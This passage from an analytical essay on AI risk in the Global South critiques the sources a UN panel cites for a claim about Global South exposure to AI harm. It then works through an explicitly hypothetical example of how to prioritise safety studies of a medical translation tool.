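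Adan mainly replies that AI capabilities spread. Technology gets cheaper, people share knowledge, and important tools are put online for free. In a few years, many countries may be able to create a danger that only a few can create today. A monitoring system that covers only the current developers could therefore be out of date by the time it is running well.

Setting one up elsewhere takes time, but some of the people needed already do related work. Adan points out that several countries in the Global South have gained expertise by collecting and labelling data for AI. Anthony and colleagues report that contract workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines review hundreds of items a day, some of them horrific, often with little or no mental health support. These workers may be among the first to notice a model's errors in Swahili or Tagalog. A developer could ask them to report these errors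 and pay them for the extra work, which might cost less than waiting until a newspaper finds someone who has been harmed.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because those who emphasise frontier developers are mostly thinking of shared hazards, while those who emphasise poor countries are mostly thinking of local faults and uses. They mainly disagree about how to divide money between rare events that could kill millions and common ones that each harm a few people, and knowing which countries have the least evidence does not settle that question.

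### The sources for the UN Panel's claim

The UN Panel takes a position on part of this question. Its preliminary report says that the Global South is "disproportionately exposed due to structural vulnerabilities", and gives as reasons a reliance on foreign software, limited capacity to withstand and reduce harm, and gaps in data that make systems work less well locally. It cites three works, numbered 224 to 226:

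- Number 224, *Artificial intelligence colonialism* (Regilme, 2024), argues that the AI industry exploits workers and damages the environment in the Global South. Its abstract does not mention reliance on foreign software or the capacity to respond to harm.
- Number 225 is a 2026 article by Barnett-Itzhaki on AI's water footprint.
- Number 226, the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2025* (2025), is the International Energy Agency's review of the supply of and demand for minerals used in energy technology. None of its chapter titles mentions AI.

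These sources suit a different statement, the one just before this in the Panel's report. It covers energy, water, minerals and electronic waste, and says that the environmental and social effects fall disproportionately on the Global South. It already cites Regilme, and the other two works would fit there too. The most likely explanation is that somebody attached the references to the wrong paragraph.

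The Panel's statement that the Global South is also "disproportionately vulnerable" to misuse may have a similar problem. It cites the dataset of stereotypes, which is number 46 in the reference list. A neighbouring sentence about the limited range of languages and cultures in AI systems cites numbers 43 to 45. If the Panel meant to cite 43 to 46 there, the claim about misuse would have no source.

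The claim could still be true despite the wrong reference. But "exposed" and "vulnerable" mean different things, and the Panel gives nearly the same reasons for both. If exposure means how often people encounter a system, the lower rate of chatbot use in the Global South suggests that the average person there is less exposed than the average person in the Global North. The claim about vulnerability is more plausible. Abungu and colleagues give arguments for it, and the dangerous errors in Tigrinya and Amharic translations support the part about systems working badly in local conditions.

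The Panel could fix this by splitting the sentence in two. The first would say that people in many poorer countries are probably more vulnerable to AI harms because they have fewer ways to prevent and repair them. The second would say that nobody has yet compared their overall exposure with that of people in rich countries. In the IPCC's terms, the first statement would have limited evidence, even if most experts agreed with it.

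### Choosing where to do the next study

Even a correct statement that one region is more vulnerable would not tell a funder where to send researchers. A study is worth most where its result is likely to change what somebody does:

value of a study = chance that it changes the decision × harm prevented by the change

Suppose a regional health body uses a translation tool in four languages and can pay for one study (all figures are invented). In each language, the tool prevents 100 serious injuries a year because patients get treatment sooner. If the tool is safe, its errors cause 20 injuries a year, for a net reduction of 80. If it is dangerous, they cause 300, for a net increase of 200. A study would show for certain which is true.

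| Language | Chance that the tool is dangerous | Decision without a study | Injuries a study would prevent each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well tested | 2% | Keep | 4 |
| Untested | 25% | Keep | 50 |
| Many known errors | 90% | Withdraw | 8 |
| Untested, and patients use the tool on their own phones | 25% | None possible | 0 |

The health body should study the untested language in the second row. Without a study, it would keep the tool there, because the expected benefit is slightly larger than the expected harm (0.75 × 80 − 0.25 × 200 = 10). But there is a one in four chance that keeping it is a mistake, and discovering this would prevent 200 injuries a year.

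Of the four languages, the tool is probably most dangerous in the one with many known errors, but that language is a poor choice for a study. The health body already knows enough to withdraw the tool there, and a study would help only if the tool turned out to be safe, which is unlikely. Waiting for the results before withdrawing it would cause more injuries than the study could prevent.

Studying the well-tested language could still take priority if the finding carried over to other languages. If it also held for 12 more languages with the same 2% chance of danger, the study would prevent 52 injuries a year, slightly more than the study of the untested language.

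For the patients who use their own phones, a study would be worthless only because the health body cannot act on the results, but the developer could. If the developer agreed in advance to repair any dangerous fault the researchers found, reducing the injuries from 300 to 20, the study would prevent an average of 70 injuries a year (0.25 × 280). The health body should ask for that agreement before it decides which study to pay for.
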